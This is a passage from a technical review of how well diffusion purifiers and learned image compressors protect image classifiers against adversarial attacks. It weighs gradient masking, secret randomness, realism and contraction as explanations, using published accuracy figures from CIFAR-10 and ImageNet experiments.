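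Yuezhang and Wei's attacks on CIFAR-10 appear to have been fairly weak. Each of the 40 PGD steps moved a pixel by one-thirtieth of the limit, so a pixel could travel at most 1.33 times the limit in total, compared with five times the limit over Liu and colleagues' 20 steps. This short path matters when changing random draws keep changing the direction of the steps. Without fixed draws, the final perturbations had an average L2 length of 1.08, or 1.19 with averaging. Uniform random noise with the same limit has a length of 1.00 and the maximum is 1.74, so the attacks left much of their allowance unused.

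The ImageNet scores are even less certain. A full-gradient attack would have taken too long, so Yuezhang and Wei used BPDA with the identity, which *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found to be a poor match for a diffusion purifier. When Kassis and colleagues purified each CIFAR-10 image ten times and took a majority vote, DiffPure kept 72.27% accuracy under BPDA but 39.45% under an attack with full gradients. The 29.5% accuracy that remained under attack on ImageNet is therefore a loose upper limit.

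The two studies agree on the main result for CIFAR-10, despite using different classifiers and attack settings. The surviving accuracy was 16.8% in one and 23.7% in the other. For DDIM, Yuezhang and Wei measured 10.9%. They also tested a version that skips the forward noise and runs only the reverse stage. When the attacker knew the random draws, this version kept 34.9% accuracy, more than the complete purifier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that forward noise provides the robustness, and Yuezhang and Wei instead attribute the remaining robustness to contraction.

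### Why averaging gradients doesn't recover the best attack

EOT optimises for the average over random draws, but the defender uses a single draw. Yuezhang and Wei therefore describe EOT as a transfer attack, which the attacker designs on one system and uses on another.

Yuezhang and Wei found that the random draws caused about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as small changes to the input did. Perturbations made for two different sets of draws had a correlation of only 0.08, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction and 0 would mean they were at right angles. This explains why a perturbation made for one known set of draws did so little damage under another.

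Averaging over 15 draws raised the correlation between EOT's perturbation and the best known-draw attack to 0.17. Two random directions in a CIFAR-10 image typically have a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative. EOT had therefore found a useful direction, but only 17% of its perturbation's length lay along the most effective direction for the draw in use.

A simple model suggests why more samples would help only up to a point. Suppose the best direction for each draw combines a part that all draws share with a part peculiar to that draw, and the peculiar parts are at right angles to one another. If the directions for two draws have correlation r, then the average over m draws has a correlation with the direction for a new draw of

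r / √(r + (1 − r)/m).

With r = 0.08, this gives 0.21 for 15 draws. As m grows, the parts specific to each draw cancel and the result approaches √r, or 0.28. It never reaches 1, because averaging can recover only the part shared across draws. Real perturbations are less regular than this, but Liu and colleagues found the same levelling off. As they averaged over more draws, the perturbation became more like the known-draw attack and accuracy fell, but both changes slowed.

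Yuezhang and Wei expected a perturbation to become more effective as it turned towards the best direction, as in their cap model. The remainder shrank as the correlation rose. However, the attacks without known draws all had correlations below about 0.2, and the known-draw attack had a correlation of 1, with no attacks in between. They filled the gap with artificial mixtures of the best direction and random ones, and the remainder declined smoothly across these mixtures.

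Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging gradients across draws can weaken an attack. Suppose one perturbation would fool one group of draws and a very different perturbation would fool another. The average gradient then leads to a compromise that may fool neither. They prove that if the two best perturbations are far enough apart, an attacker does better by choosing one group and ignoring the other. Their attack estimates which draws share a weakness and gives those draws' gradients more weight.

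Kassis and colleagues dispute the benefit of the selective attack. After they corrected what they considered errors in earlier gradient code, DiffPure's accuracy under majority voting was 39.45% against ordinary averaging and 38.28% against the selective attack, a difference of three images out of 256. On GDMP, the selective attack did worse, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8% for ordinary averaging. But when one failure in ten draws counted as a successful attack, the selective attack reduced DiffPure to 10.16% and ordinary averaging reduced it to 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, although this one amounts to 18 images and may be real.

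### Does protection from secret draws count?

Yuezhang and Wei call the remainder gradient masking. That term is accurate only if some perturbation within the limit would fool the defence on most draws and the attacker fails to find it. If no such perturbation exists, an attacker who doesn't know the draws can't fool the defence on most of them, even with better gradients.

Randomised smoothing shows that the two cases can look alike in a fixed-randomness test. An attacker who knows the noise in a single noisy copy may easily change that copy's label, even with a perturbation inside the certified radius, but the same perturbation can't change the result of the vote over many copies. A defence can therefore score low when the attacker knows the draws and still give real protection when they are secret. Liu and colleagues similarly note that an average over many draws may be smooth even when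 each single run has steep directions.

They also tested directly whether one perturbation can work for many draws. They gave the attacker 128 known sets of noise and averaged the gradients over all of them. Moving the images in the resulting direction raised the loss much less than an attack on one known set. They take this as evidence that no single direction defeats every draw. But they computed the direction from a single gradient step, and an attack with many steps might still find a perturbation that works for many draws.

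The majority-vote results suggest that many such perturbations exist. To change the result of a vote over ten purified copies, an attacker has to fool several draws at once. Kassis and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy under voting from 91.02% to 39.45% without exceeding 8/255, so they succeeded on about half of all images. Some of these votes may have been close, since the defence became more robust when the vote included more copies. For the 39% of images still classified correctly, nobody knows whether a suitable perturbation exists.

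Longer attacks also keep lowering accuracy. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues reduced a purifier's accuracy from 46.92% to 35.31% by increasing the attack from 20 steps with 10 draws to 200 steps with 20 draws. This took about seven days on eight graphics cards for 1,024 images. The computation required is a practical deterrent, but it doesn't show that the images still classified correctly are safe.

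An attacker may not need a perturbation that works on most draws if the system allows repeated attempts. If a perturbation fools a share p of draws, at least one of M attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^M.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 89% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that, under attack, 46.3% of images purified with DiffPure got the right label on some of ten draws and the wrong label on others. When they counted an image as a failure if any of its ten draws got the wrong label, accuracy fell below 30% for all three purifiers they tested.

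This measure also counts mistakes that no attack caused. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DiffPure classified 90.98% of clean images correctly on an average draw, but only 76.56% correctly on all ten. Kassis and colleagues checked ten draws at every step of their attack and stopped at the first failure, which made random mistakes even more likely to be counted. Their 17.19% is a fair estimate of the risk if attackers can retry freely, as they can with a spam filter. It is less informative about a system that allows one attempt, and it isn't a fixed-randomness result, because the attacker never learns the draws.

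Voting reduces the effect of a single lucky draw, but it also gives the attacker a more predictable target. Kassis and colleagues exploited this with an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. They limited the change with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, instead of a maximum change per pixel. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy was about 3% on CIFAR-10 with votes over 128 copies, and 0% on ImageNet with votes over eight. The perturbations could exceed 8/255, so the results don't show how many images are vulnerable within that limit, but they do show that secret draws offer little protection against some changes that are hard to see.

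### Purifiers with more noise, and newer defences

If secret randomness provides much of the protection, adding more of it should raise measured robustness. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding a corrector, an extra sampling stage that injects noise during the reverse process. Accuracy under L-infinity attacks rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 89.26% to 85.25%. Under L2 attacks, accuracy fell slightly, from 75.78% to 74.22%. The attacker didn't know the random draws in these tests, so the L-infinity gain could come from better purification or from a harder search for adversarial examples.

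The ImageNet score of NADD, the noise-amplifying purifier from 2026, is ambiguous in the same way. More noise can change how much of the perturbation reaches the classifier, and it can also make the gradient vary more between draws. The accuracy score alone doesn't separate these effects. Separating them would require attacking the purifier with its random draws known to the attacker, with and without the amplification, and checking whether amplification raises the accuracy under attack.

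More noise does not always help. *DiffAttack* (2023) varied the length of the forward stage on CIFAR-10 and found the best robustness at a moderate setting. A short stage made it easier for the attacker to compute useful gradients, while a long one damaged the images so much that the classifier made mistakes even without an attack. Randomness in the reverse stage made little difference in Liu and colleagues' tests of EDM, a newer type of diffusion model. Accuracy was 62.50% with fresh noise in that stage and 60.45% without it. The forward noise was secret in both cases, which may have been enough protection.

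Liu and colleagues also tried to improve the part of the defence that doesn't depend on secrecy. They reshaped adversarial perturbations so that their values followed a Gaussian distribution, then trained the diffusion model to remove them as well as ordinary noise. This raised the DDPM purifier's accuracy from 47.27% to 51.46% when the attacker didn't know the random draws. Accuracy also rose when the attacker knew every draw, so at least some of the improvement came from better purification.

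Few newer evaluations include that check. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the attacked image only to guide the result. The MimicDiffusion paper reported accuracy of more than 92% on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues found that the original attack had missed the gradient through the guidance, which requires second derivatives. When they included that gradient, accuracy fell to between 25% and 28% under majority voting, and to below 5% when a single failure in 128 draws counted against the defence. Most of the reported robustness therefore came from the missing gradient, a simpler kind of masking, and they showed this without fixing the draws.

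*TARO* (2026) proposes a purifier that uses a diffusion model to optimise the image. It reports that the smooth attack from *DiffBreak* reduced a DiffPure-type defence to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while its own method remained substantially more robust. One of its tests matched the random seeds, but the attacker designed the adversarial images against the DiffPure-type defence and then transferred them to the new purifier. A fixed-randomness test would have to give the attacker the new purifier's gradients as well as its random draws.

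## Experiments on distance to the original and realism of the reconstruction

Diffusion purifiers keep some accuracy even when the attacker knows every random draw. According to the natural-structure explanation, this is because the purifier turns the attacked image back into a proper photograph. That could mean the output is closer to the clean original than the attacked image was, or only that it looks more like photographs in general. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

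### Distance from the clean original

The DiffPure paper described the method's outputs as matching the clean images. To check this, Yuezhang and Wei attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at a limit of 8/255, purified them, and measured how far the results were from the originals. They also computed structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images.

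| Purifier | L2 distance from the original, before → after | Largest change to one value, before → after | SSIM, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.08 → 3.64 | 0.031 → 0.316 | 0.965 → 0.796 |
| Reverse stage only | 1.15 → 3.08 | 0.031 → 0.270 | 0.965 → 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.08 → 2.81 | 0.031 → 0.242 | 0.964 → 0.869 |

Purification moved the images farther from their originals by all three measures. It did the same on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, where the L2 distance grew from 3.5 to 17.7.

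These results rule out the stricter version of the natural-structure explanation for these purifiers and attacks of the usual size. They don't show that the perturbation survived, because the distance has two parts:

g(x + δ) − x = [g(x + δ) − g(x)] + [g(x) − x].

The first bracket is what remains of the perturbation, and the second is the purifier's error on the clean image. Nearly all of the 3.64 seems to come from the purifier's error. When Yuezhang and Wei replaced the attack with uniform random noise of length 1.00, the output was still 3.60 from the original.

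Most of that error is random. Purifying the same image with different random draws produced changes with an average correlation of only 0.22, which implies that about 78% of the squared distance varies from draw to draw. Averaging many outputs would cancel that part but still leave an image about 1.7 from the original, further than the attacked image was.

The purifier brings an image closer to the original if the noise is large enough. Random noise of length 4.0 shrank to 3.8, 8.0 to 5.3, and 16.1 to 9.3. An adversarial perturbation is smaller than the error the purifier makes anyway, so removing the perturbation completely would hardly change the distance to the original.

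The purifier's error does fairly little harm for its size. Yuezhang and Wei's classifier was still 86% accurate on purified clean images, while uniform noise of slightly smaller length did much more damage to Dziedzic and Krishnan's classifier. The classifiers differ, but the gap suggests that a model of natural images helps to keep a picture recognisable when the error is large, which is a separate benefit from removing an attack.

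Closeness to the original also does not predict which purifier is most robust. DDIM's outputs were the closest to the originals and the most similar in structure, but DDIM was the least accurate of the three when the attacker knew the random draws.

An earlier study found that preprocessing can move attacked images further from the originals, even when the preprocessor was trained to remove perturbations. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked a preprocessing network and a CIFAR-10 classifier together. The attacked images were at an average L1 distance of 7.51 from the originals, and preprocessing increased this to 18.68. They concluded that the attacker can make the preprocessor itself produce a damaging output. Without the same measurement on clean images, it is unclear how much of the extra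 distance the attack caused.

### Maps of how purifiers respond to small changes

Average distances don't show what happens at individual pixels. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps this for blurring, JPEG and several diffusion purifiers on ImageNet-type pictures. The method has four steps:

1. Purify the image ten times and average the outputs to get a baseline.
2. Move every pixel value of the image up or down by 16/255 at random, purify the result ten times, and average again. Repeat this with five random patterns.
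3. Subtract the baseline from each of the five averages to get five responses for every pixel value.
4. Label the value "purified" if all five responses are at most 2/255. Label it "smooth" if all five are larger and have the same sign, even though the random changes went both ways. Label everything else "sensitive".

The paper reports many smooth locations on the map and fewer purified ones, whereas most would be purified if purifiers restored the original values. It concludes that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often push the pixel in a consistent direction, whichever way the perturbation moved it.

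The evidence for this is limited because the paper bases the conclusion on example maps, without giving the share of pixels in each category, and used random changes rather than attacks. The labels may also be unreliable for diffusion purifiers. Yuezhang and Wei's ImageNet distances suggest that averaging ten runs would still leave random variation of around 3/255 per value, above the threshold. All five comparisons use the same baseline, so an error in it can shift all five responses in the same direction. Some locations would then look smooth even if the perturbation had no effect there, and few would qualify as purified. This problem doesn't affect deterministic operations such as JPEG.

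### Similarity to real photographs as a set

A purifier might produce a natural photograph without reproducing the original one. Researchers usually test this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images rather than individual pairs. A trained network turns each image into a list of features, and the FID is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the sets are more alike.

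Yuezhang and Wei found that purification lowered the FID between attacked and clean CIFAR-10 images, so the attacked images, as a set, became more like real ones, as DiffPure's theory predicts. If this explained the robustness, purifiers with a lower FID should be more robust. The table compares the FID after purification with accuracy against an attacker who knows the random draws.

| Purification steps | DDPM: FID / accuracy | Reverse stage only: FID / accuracy | DDIM: FID / accuracy |
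|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.198 / 1.0% | 0.150 / 3.5% | 0.225 / 0.4% |
| 50 | 0.154 / 8.6% | 0.161 / 18.5% | 0.179 / 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.140 / 23.7% | 0.184 / 34.9% | 0.145 / 10.9% |
| 150 | 0.139 / 35.3% | 0.201 / 43.0% | 0.148 / 15.6% |

With DDPM, the FID improved as accuracy rose, but with the reverse stage alone it got worse while accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. At 100 steps, DDPM and DDIM had almost the same FID, but DDPM was more than twice as accurate. Small differences in FID mean little here, because Yuezhang and Wei had only about 1,000 images and used a reduced set of features, though the trend for the reverse stage is harder to dismiss.

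They also compared each purified image with its original using CLIP's representations, which reflect an image's content more than its exact pixels. With 20 steps, all three purifiers brought the attacked images closer to their originals by this measure, yet accuracy under attack was at most 3.5%. With 150 steps, all three moved them further away, and accuracy was much higher.

Realism also does not guarantee robustness. A defence that ignored its input and returned a random photograph would match the distribution of real images perfectly, but the classifier would usually give the wrong label. Realism protects a label only if the output also keeps the content of the input, and an attacker can try to change that content. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that attacks computed through a simplified three-step diffusion purifier, without using DiffPure's gradients,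 fooled a system with DiffPure on 63.6% of ImageNet-type pictures at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

### Varying realism in learned compressors

The strongest evidence that realism matters comes from *Keep It Real*, in which Räber and colleagues tested learned image compressors. These are autoencoders that their designers train to minimise

rate − β × realism + λ × distortion.

The rate is the length of the compressed code, distortion is the average difference between each picture and its reconstruction, and realism is how closely the reconstructions as a group match real pictures. When β is zero, the compressor stays close to the original and tends to leave out texture it can't recover. When β is high, it adds plausible texture, such as leaves on a tree, even if the details are wrong. Blau and Michaeli proved in 2018 that distortion and realism trade off against each other, so the more realistic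 reconstruction is often further from its original.

Two compressors, MRIC and CRDR, let the user choose β without switching networks. Varying β within one of them is therefore a better test of realism than comparing unrelated compressors. Both are also deterministic, so secret random draws can't explain their robustness.

Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of ResNet-50 and ran PGD through the whole system for 400 steps on 5,000 images. The table also gives accuracy under attack as a share of accuracy on clean images.

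| Perturbation limit | Low realism: accuracy | Low realism: share of clean accuracy | High realism: accuracy | High realism: share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.14% | 100% | 62.02% | 100% |
| 2/255 | 19.60% | 42% | 36.92% | 60% |
| 4/255 | 7.68% | 17% | 19.22% | 31% |
| 8/255 | 1.52% | 3% | 6.46% | 10% |
| 16/255 | 0.26% | 1% | 1.30% | 2% |

At 4/255, accuracy under attack was 2.5 times as high in the high-realism setting as in the low-realism one. Part of that advantage existed before the attack, because the classifier recognised far more of the realistic reconstructions. As a share of clean accuracy, the advantage shrinks to about 1.9 times.

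In further tests, Räber and colleagues varied realism and distortion separately. Robust accuracy rose steadily with realism but peaked at a particular level of distortion, much like the recovery window. This level was higher when realism was higher. They suggest that realistic detail prevents the artefacts that otherwise make heavy compression harmful, so the defender can compress more.

### Checks for gradient masking

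A realistic compressor might seem robust only because its gradients are harder to use. Räber and colleagues checked for this in several ways.

Räber and colleagues first raised the perturbation limit. If an attack has useful gradients, a large enough limit should bring accuracy close to zero, and at 16/255 it did so for both CRDR settings and JPEG. Hyperprior, a compressor trained for low distortion, still had 77.84% accuracy after 400 steps. When they replaced its gradient with random numbers, accuracy was 76.58%, so the real gradient was no better than a random direction.

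They then attacked Hyperprior without its own gradients. At 4/255, an attack that ignored the compressor left 48.76% accuracy, while the attack through the compressor left 78.84%. BPDA reduced accuracy to 10.94% with the identity, and to 0.98% with the gradients of a separate network that imitated the compressor. Hyperprior therefore provided almost no real protection. Learned compressors round their internal codes, which is a likely place for the gradient to get lost.

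High-realism CRDR did better on this test. At 4/255, its own gradients were more effective than either substitute, reducing accuracy to 35.88% after ten steps, compared with 47.62% for the imitating network and 56.36% for the identity. Plots of the loss around attacked images were about equally rough at both realism settings, with standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.32, compared with 0.05 for the classifier alone. Räber and colleagues concluded that realism doesn't add to gradient masking.

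Other results suggest that it adds a little. One attack took gradients through CRDR at a different realism setting from the defence's. Against the low-realism defence, the defence's own setting gave the best gradients. Against the high-realism defence at 8/255, gradients from a less realistic setting worked better, reducing accuracy to 21.2% instead of 24.3%. At 16/255, ten steps with the true gradients left 13.93% accuracy, but the imitating network's gradients left 7.98%. An attacker shouldn't do better with an approximation, so the true gradients partly masked the defence's weakness.

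The number of steps made a larger difference:

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

At 8/255, high-realism accuracy fell by almost three-quarters between 10 and 400 steps and was still falling. Most of the paper's other comparisons used only ten steps, so their scores are probably much too high. At 4/255, accuracy had nearly levelled off by 400 steps, so the difference between 19.22% and 7.68% is the most reliable evidence that realism helps, although a different kind of attack might still reduce it.

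*Keep It Real* also corrected an earlier result about repeated compression. Räber and colleagues had reported in their previous study, *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, that compressing an image several times in a row made the defence much stronger. The later tests, which applied JPEG 50 times, showed that the extra rounds had mostly weakened the attack's gradient. Accuracy was 67.92% when the attack took its gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% when it took them through a single round.

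### Does realism cause the improvement?

Changing β also raised accuracy on clean images by about 16 percentage points in CRDR, which suggests that the classifier became more confident about many of the images it already got right. A small perturbation can change the label of an image that the classifier barely recognises after compression. Dividing by clean accuracy accounts for the images that were already misclassified, but not for how close the others were to the decision boundary. Realism could therefore help by making the reconstructions easier to classify, without removing any more of the perturbation. Measuring the difference between the clean and attacked reconstructions at each setting would help to separate these effects.

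Comparisons between compressors don't show a consistent benefit from realism. The table gives ResNet-50's lowest accuracy at 4/255 across Räber and colleagues' main set of attacks, most of which took ten steps. It leaves out the 400-step attack, which they ran on only some of the compressors.

| Compressor | Main training goal or setting | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of clean accuracy |
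|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | Low distortion | 78.73% | 0.98% | 1% |
| HiFiC | Realism | 61.53% | 11.83% | 19% |
| ELIC | Low distortion | 60.03% | 16.43% | 27% |
| CRDR | Low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 35% |
| CRDR | High realism | 61.72% | 34.50% | 56% |
| MRIC | Low realism | 52.80% | 26.68% | 51% |
| MRIC | High realism | 63.06% | 39.00% | 62% |

HiFiC, ELIC and high-realism CRDR all had clean accuracy of 60–62%, but their accuracy under attack ranged from about 12% to 35%. ELIC was more accurate under attack than HiFiC, even though only HiFiC is designed for realism. MRIC at low realism also beat HiFiC, although MRIC was tested against fewer kinds of attack. Higher realism helped within both CRDR and MRIC, but other differences between the compressors mattered at least as much.

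*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* had found the same pattern when comparing ELIC and HiFiC at almost equal file sizes, 0.14 and 0.15 bits per pixel. ResNet-50 was 98% accurate on clean Imagenette pictures with either compressor. Under an attack of ten gradient steps computed through the compressor at 4/255, its accuracy was 54% with ELIC and 38% with HiFiC. For a vision transformer, the figures were 50% and 26%. These attacks were short, so the gap might narrow with more steps. A generator that is free to invent detail may also give an attacker more ways to influence it. In *Keep It Real*, the attacked reconstructions still looked realistic, although the attack could change the invented details.

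Realism also did not help classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 leading ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Accuracy under attack fell for all of them, by 3.9 to 6.0 points at 4/255, while clean accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.7 points. They suggest that compression removes features that these classifiers rely on, or that the classifiers have adapted too closely to clean images and the perturbations used in their training.

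This test used a high-quality setting that changes the pictures less, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from stronger compression. But if realistic reconstruction reliably removed perturbations, it should have offset at least some of the damage. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar loss on CIFAR-10, where adversarially trained classifiers could become less robust with denoising networks in front of them. Retraining the denoisers on attacks against the whole system helped but didn't fully solve the problem.

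The evidence leaves out the most realistic compressors, which use diffusion models and needed too much compute for Räber and colleagues to attack at scale. They did test a diffusion purifier on 64 ImageNet pictures that had been classified correctly. After 50 to 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, an average of 28.1% were still classified correctly. Adjusting for mistakes on clean images lowers this to about 20%, compared with 8.86% for high-realism CRDR after 100 steps. But the purifier's random draws were hidden from the attacker, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of realism.

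### Noise with and without denoising

Removing the reconstruction step also tests the role of natural structure. If adding noise alone works as well as adding noise and then denoising, restoring a natural signal can't be the main source of protection.

The closest match between full purification and noise alone comes from speech rather than images. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that decide whether two recordings come from the same person. It compares a full diffusion purifier for audio with a version that stops after adding the noise, using recordings altered by a 50-step gradient attack. The two versions had nearly the same equal error rate across a range of noise levels. This is the error rate when the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often.

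Bai and colleagues then replaced the random noise with noise that a network chooses for each recording, and made the denoiser optional. Most of their system's protection comes from the noise, while the denoiser mainly makes the result sound natural. This fits the fragile-perturbation explanation if the attacker didn't plan for the purifier, but it is weaker evidence of how much protection would remain against an attacker who did.

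In images, a denoiser usually serves another purpose, as in the certified defences, where an ordinary classifier can't recognise the object through so much noise without one. More realistic denoising wasn't always better in those defences, since the sharper pictures from a full diffusion process lowered accuracy.

Yuezhang and Wei ran the opposite test by removing the forward noise from their purifier. When the attacker knew the random draws, this version was more accurate than the full purifier, so in that setting the protection came from the denoising stage. This doesn't contradict Bai and colleagues' result, because noise can disrupt a perturbation that the attacker has already fixed. Once the attacker knows the noise, only a change in how the system treats nearby images can help.

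Reconstructing a natural-looking image doesn't guarantee that the adversarial perturbation is removed. *Perceptual Deep Neural Networks* (Vargas, Liao and Kanzaki, 2020) tests a defence that replaces every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image with a prediction from its surroundings. The defence hides a different tenth of the image each time, fills the gap with a trained network, and combines the ten filled-in parts. When an attacker could change only ten pixels, the defence raised accuracy from 18.2% to 54.2%. Against PGD, which could change every pixel by up to 8/255, accuracy with the defence was 5.0%. This is probably because hiding a pixel removes an isolated change, but a perturbation spread over the whole image also alters the surroundings that the network uses to fill the gap.

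The other defence from Vargas and colleagues adds noise, enlarges the image with a generative network, and shrinks it again. It kept 69.3% accuracy against PGD, and they report that deliberately corrupting the input helped. But they also count it as an advantage that gradient-based attacks tend to do poorly when the defence changes the input substantially. Much of the 69.3% may therefore be due to gradient masking, and we can't tell from this figure whether the noise or the recreated detail provided the protection.

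### Testing the reconstruction error by itself

A more direct control would keep the length of the reconstruction error but break its connection with the image. Instead of compressing the attacked image, researchers could shuffle the values of the change that compression makes and add the result to the image. They could also add the change that compression makes to a different image. In both cases, the added error would no longer restore natural structure.

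Dziugaite and colleagues ran a control of this kind with shuffled JPEG error. Real JPEG did better than the shuffled error, but only at one compression strength. *Keep It Real* has no such control for its learned compressors, so its results can't separate the effect of realistic detail from the effect of adding an error of that size.

Adding the reconstruction error from another image would be a fairer test than shuffling individual values, because the error would keep its texture and stay spread over neighbouring pixels. This test would be most useful with attacks that ignore the defence. If the attacker knows the borrowed error, it should give as little protection as known noise does.

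## Contraction of differences between nearby images

A diffusion purifier leaves an attacked CIFAR-10 image at a distance of about 3.6 from its original, more than three times the length of the adversarial perturbation. This distance needn't matter if the purifier moves the clean and attacked versions to almost the same place. The classifier then receives two nearly identical images and gives them the same label, unless a decision boundary runs between them.

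### The anchor point and the contraction ratio

The anchor point is the image that the defence produces from the clean original, g(x). For a random defence, each set of random draws gives a different anchor point. The contraction ratio for a perturbation δ is

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ / ‖δ‖,

with the same draws for both images. The defence succeeds if the classifier labels the anchor point correctly and the remaining difference is too short to reach a boundary from there. Neither condition requires the anchor point to be close to x.

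A purifier that adds noise can't return the exact original, because the noise destroys information. In *LoRID*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024) proved that the purified image's expected distance from the clean image is at least the smallest error any denoiser could achieve at that noise level, minus the length of the adversarial perturbation. This bound rises with the noise. Their formula for the smallest error is for a signal with only two possible values, so the values it gives don't apply to photographs.

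Yuezhang and Wei measured contraction by making many copies of a CIFAR-10 image, each with random changes of up to 8/255. The copies' average distance from their centre was 1.004. After DDPM purification with the same random draws for every copy, this distance fell to 0.241. With different draws for each copy, it rose to 3.282, and it was almost as large when all the inputs were identical. The contraction can therefore be seen only when the experimenter fixes the random draws.

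### How contraction relates to robustness

Yuezhang and Wei varied the sampler and the number of purification steps, and compared the average ratio for random changes with accuracy against an attacker who knows the random draws. Each cell gives the ratio, then the accuracy.

| Purifier | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.552 / 0.1% | 0.420 / 1.0% | 0.299 / 8.6% | 0.231 / 23.7% | 0.201 / 35.3% |
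| Reverse stage only | 0.461 / 0.6% | 0.355 / 3.5% | 0.248 / 18.5% | 0.195 / 34.9% | 0.177 / 43.0% |
| DDIM | 0.641 / 0.1% | 0.499 / 0.4% | 0.364 / 2.2% | 0.281 / 10.9% | 0.241 / 15.6% |

At every number of steps, the sampler with the lowest ratio was the most accurate. The 15 results also lie close to a single curve, along which accuracy rises steadily as the ratio falls. Realism and distance from the original were not consistently related to accuracy in this way.

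The curve is S-shaped. Accuracy stays near zero until the ratio falls to about 0.3, then climbs steeply. Extending the fitted curve to a ratio of zero gives roughly the accuracy on clean images.

The bare classifier explains this shape. If a purifier multiplies every perturbation by r, an attack of size ε on the whole system is like an attack of size rε on the classifier at the anchor point. The share of images that survive is then

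accuracy ≈ P(m > rε),

where m is the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. At a ratio of 0.231, for example, an attack of 8/255 has about the effect of one of 1.8/255.

Yuezhang and Wei estimated m for each image with a binary search over attack sizes. The values formed a bell curve, plus a spike at zero for images the classifier already got wrong. When the ratio r is high, the shrunken attack size rε still exceeds m for nearly every image. As r falls, rε passes through the middle of the bell curve and many images become safe at once. When r is zero, only the images in the spike are still misclassified.

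This makes it possible to predict robustness without attacking the purifier. The prediction can use values of m measured at the clean images or at the anchor points:

| Purifier, 100 steps | Predicted from clean images | Predicted from anchor points | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 27.8% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse stage only | 45.3% | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 10.2% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are good for DDIM and fairly good for DDPM, but six points too high for the reverse stage alone, even with the anchor points. One reason could be that attacks find directions that shrink less than average. The curve is steep here, so a small error in the ratio changes the prediction a lot. The ratio also varied between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.046 for DDPM.

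The attacks were also fairly weak, so stronger ones might widen the gap between prediction and measurement.

For ImageNet, Yuezhang and Wei report only predicted robust accuracies. They measured ratios of 0.147 for DDPM, 0.165 for the continuous-time sampler VPSDE, and 0.337 for DPM-20, another continuous-time method. From the anchor points, they predicted robust accuracies of 42.2%, 38.0% and 0.5%, respectively.

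The first prediction looks too high, because the same paper's attack with known draws had already reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 29.5%. The two set-ups may differ, since accuracy on clean images was 68.5% in the attack experiment and 73.6% in the prediction.

### Why following the density gradient contracts

A simple case shows where contraction can come from. Suppose images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The gradient of the log density, called the score, points towards more probable images:

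s(x) = −Σ⁻¹(x − μ).

A purifier that takes a small step of size h along the score turns x into x − hΣ⁻¹(x − μ). If it does the same to x + δ, the mean and the starting image cancel, and the difference between the two outputs is

(I − hΣ⁻¹)δ.

In a direction where images have variance v, each step therefore multiplies the difference by 1 − h/v. Differences shrink quickly in low-variance directions and hardly shrink in high-variance ones.

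Yuezhang and Wei simulated this with 100 steps of size 0.001 in 3,072 dimensions, 40 of them wide and the rest narrow. They list the spreads as standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, but the steps would then overshoot and diverge, so these are presumably variances. If so, each step multiplies a difference by 0.999 in the wide dimensions and by 0.9 in the narrow ones. After 100 steps, 90% of the difference remains in the wide dimensions and 0.003% in the narrow ones.

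A random perturbation has about 11% of its length in the 40 wide directions, so the whole perturbation shrinks to about 10% of its original length. Nearly everything that remains is in the wide directions.

The structure of natural images determines which differences disappear. Photographs vary a great deal in relatively few ways. Yuezhang and Wei cite estimates of about 30 dimensions for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with more classes, and 45 for ImageNet. A model that has learned these regularities can suppress changes that photographs rarely show.

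This process does not use the original image as a reference. The clean image also moves along the score and loses some of its unusual detail, so both versions can end up further from the original while moving closer together.

### From the Gaussian case to diffusion models

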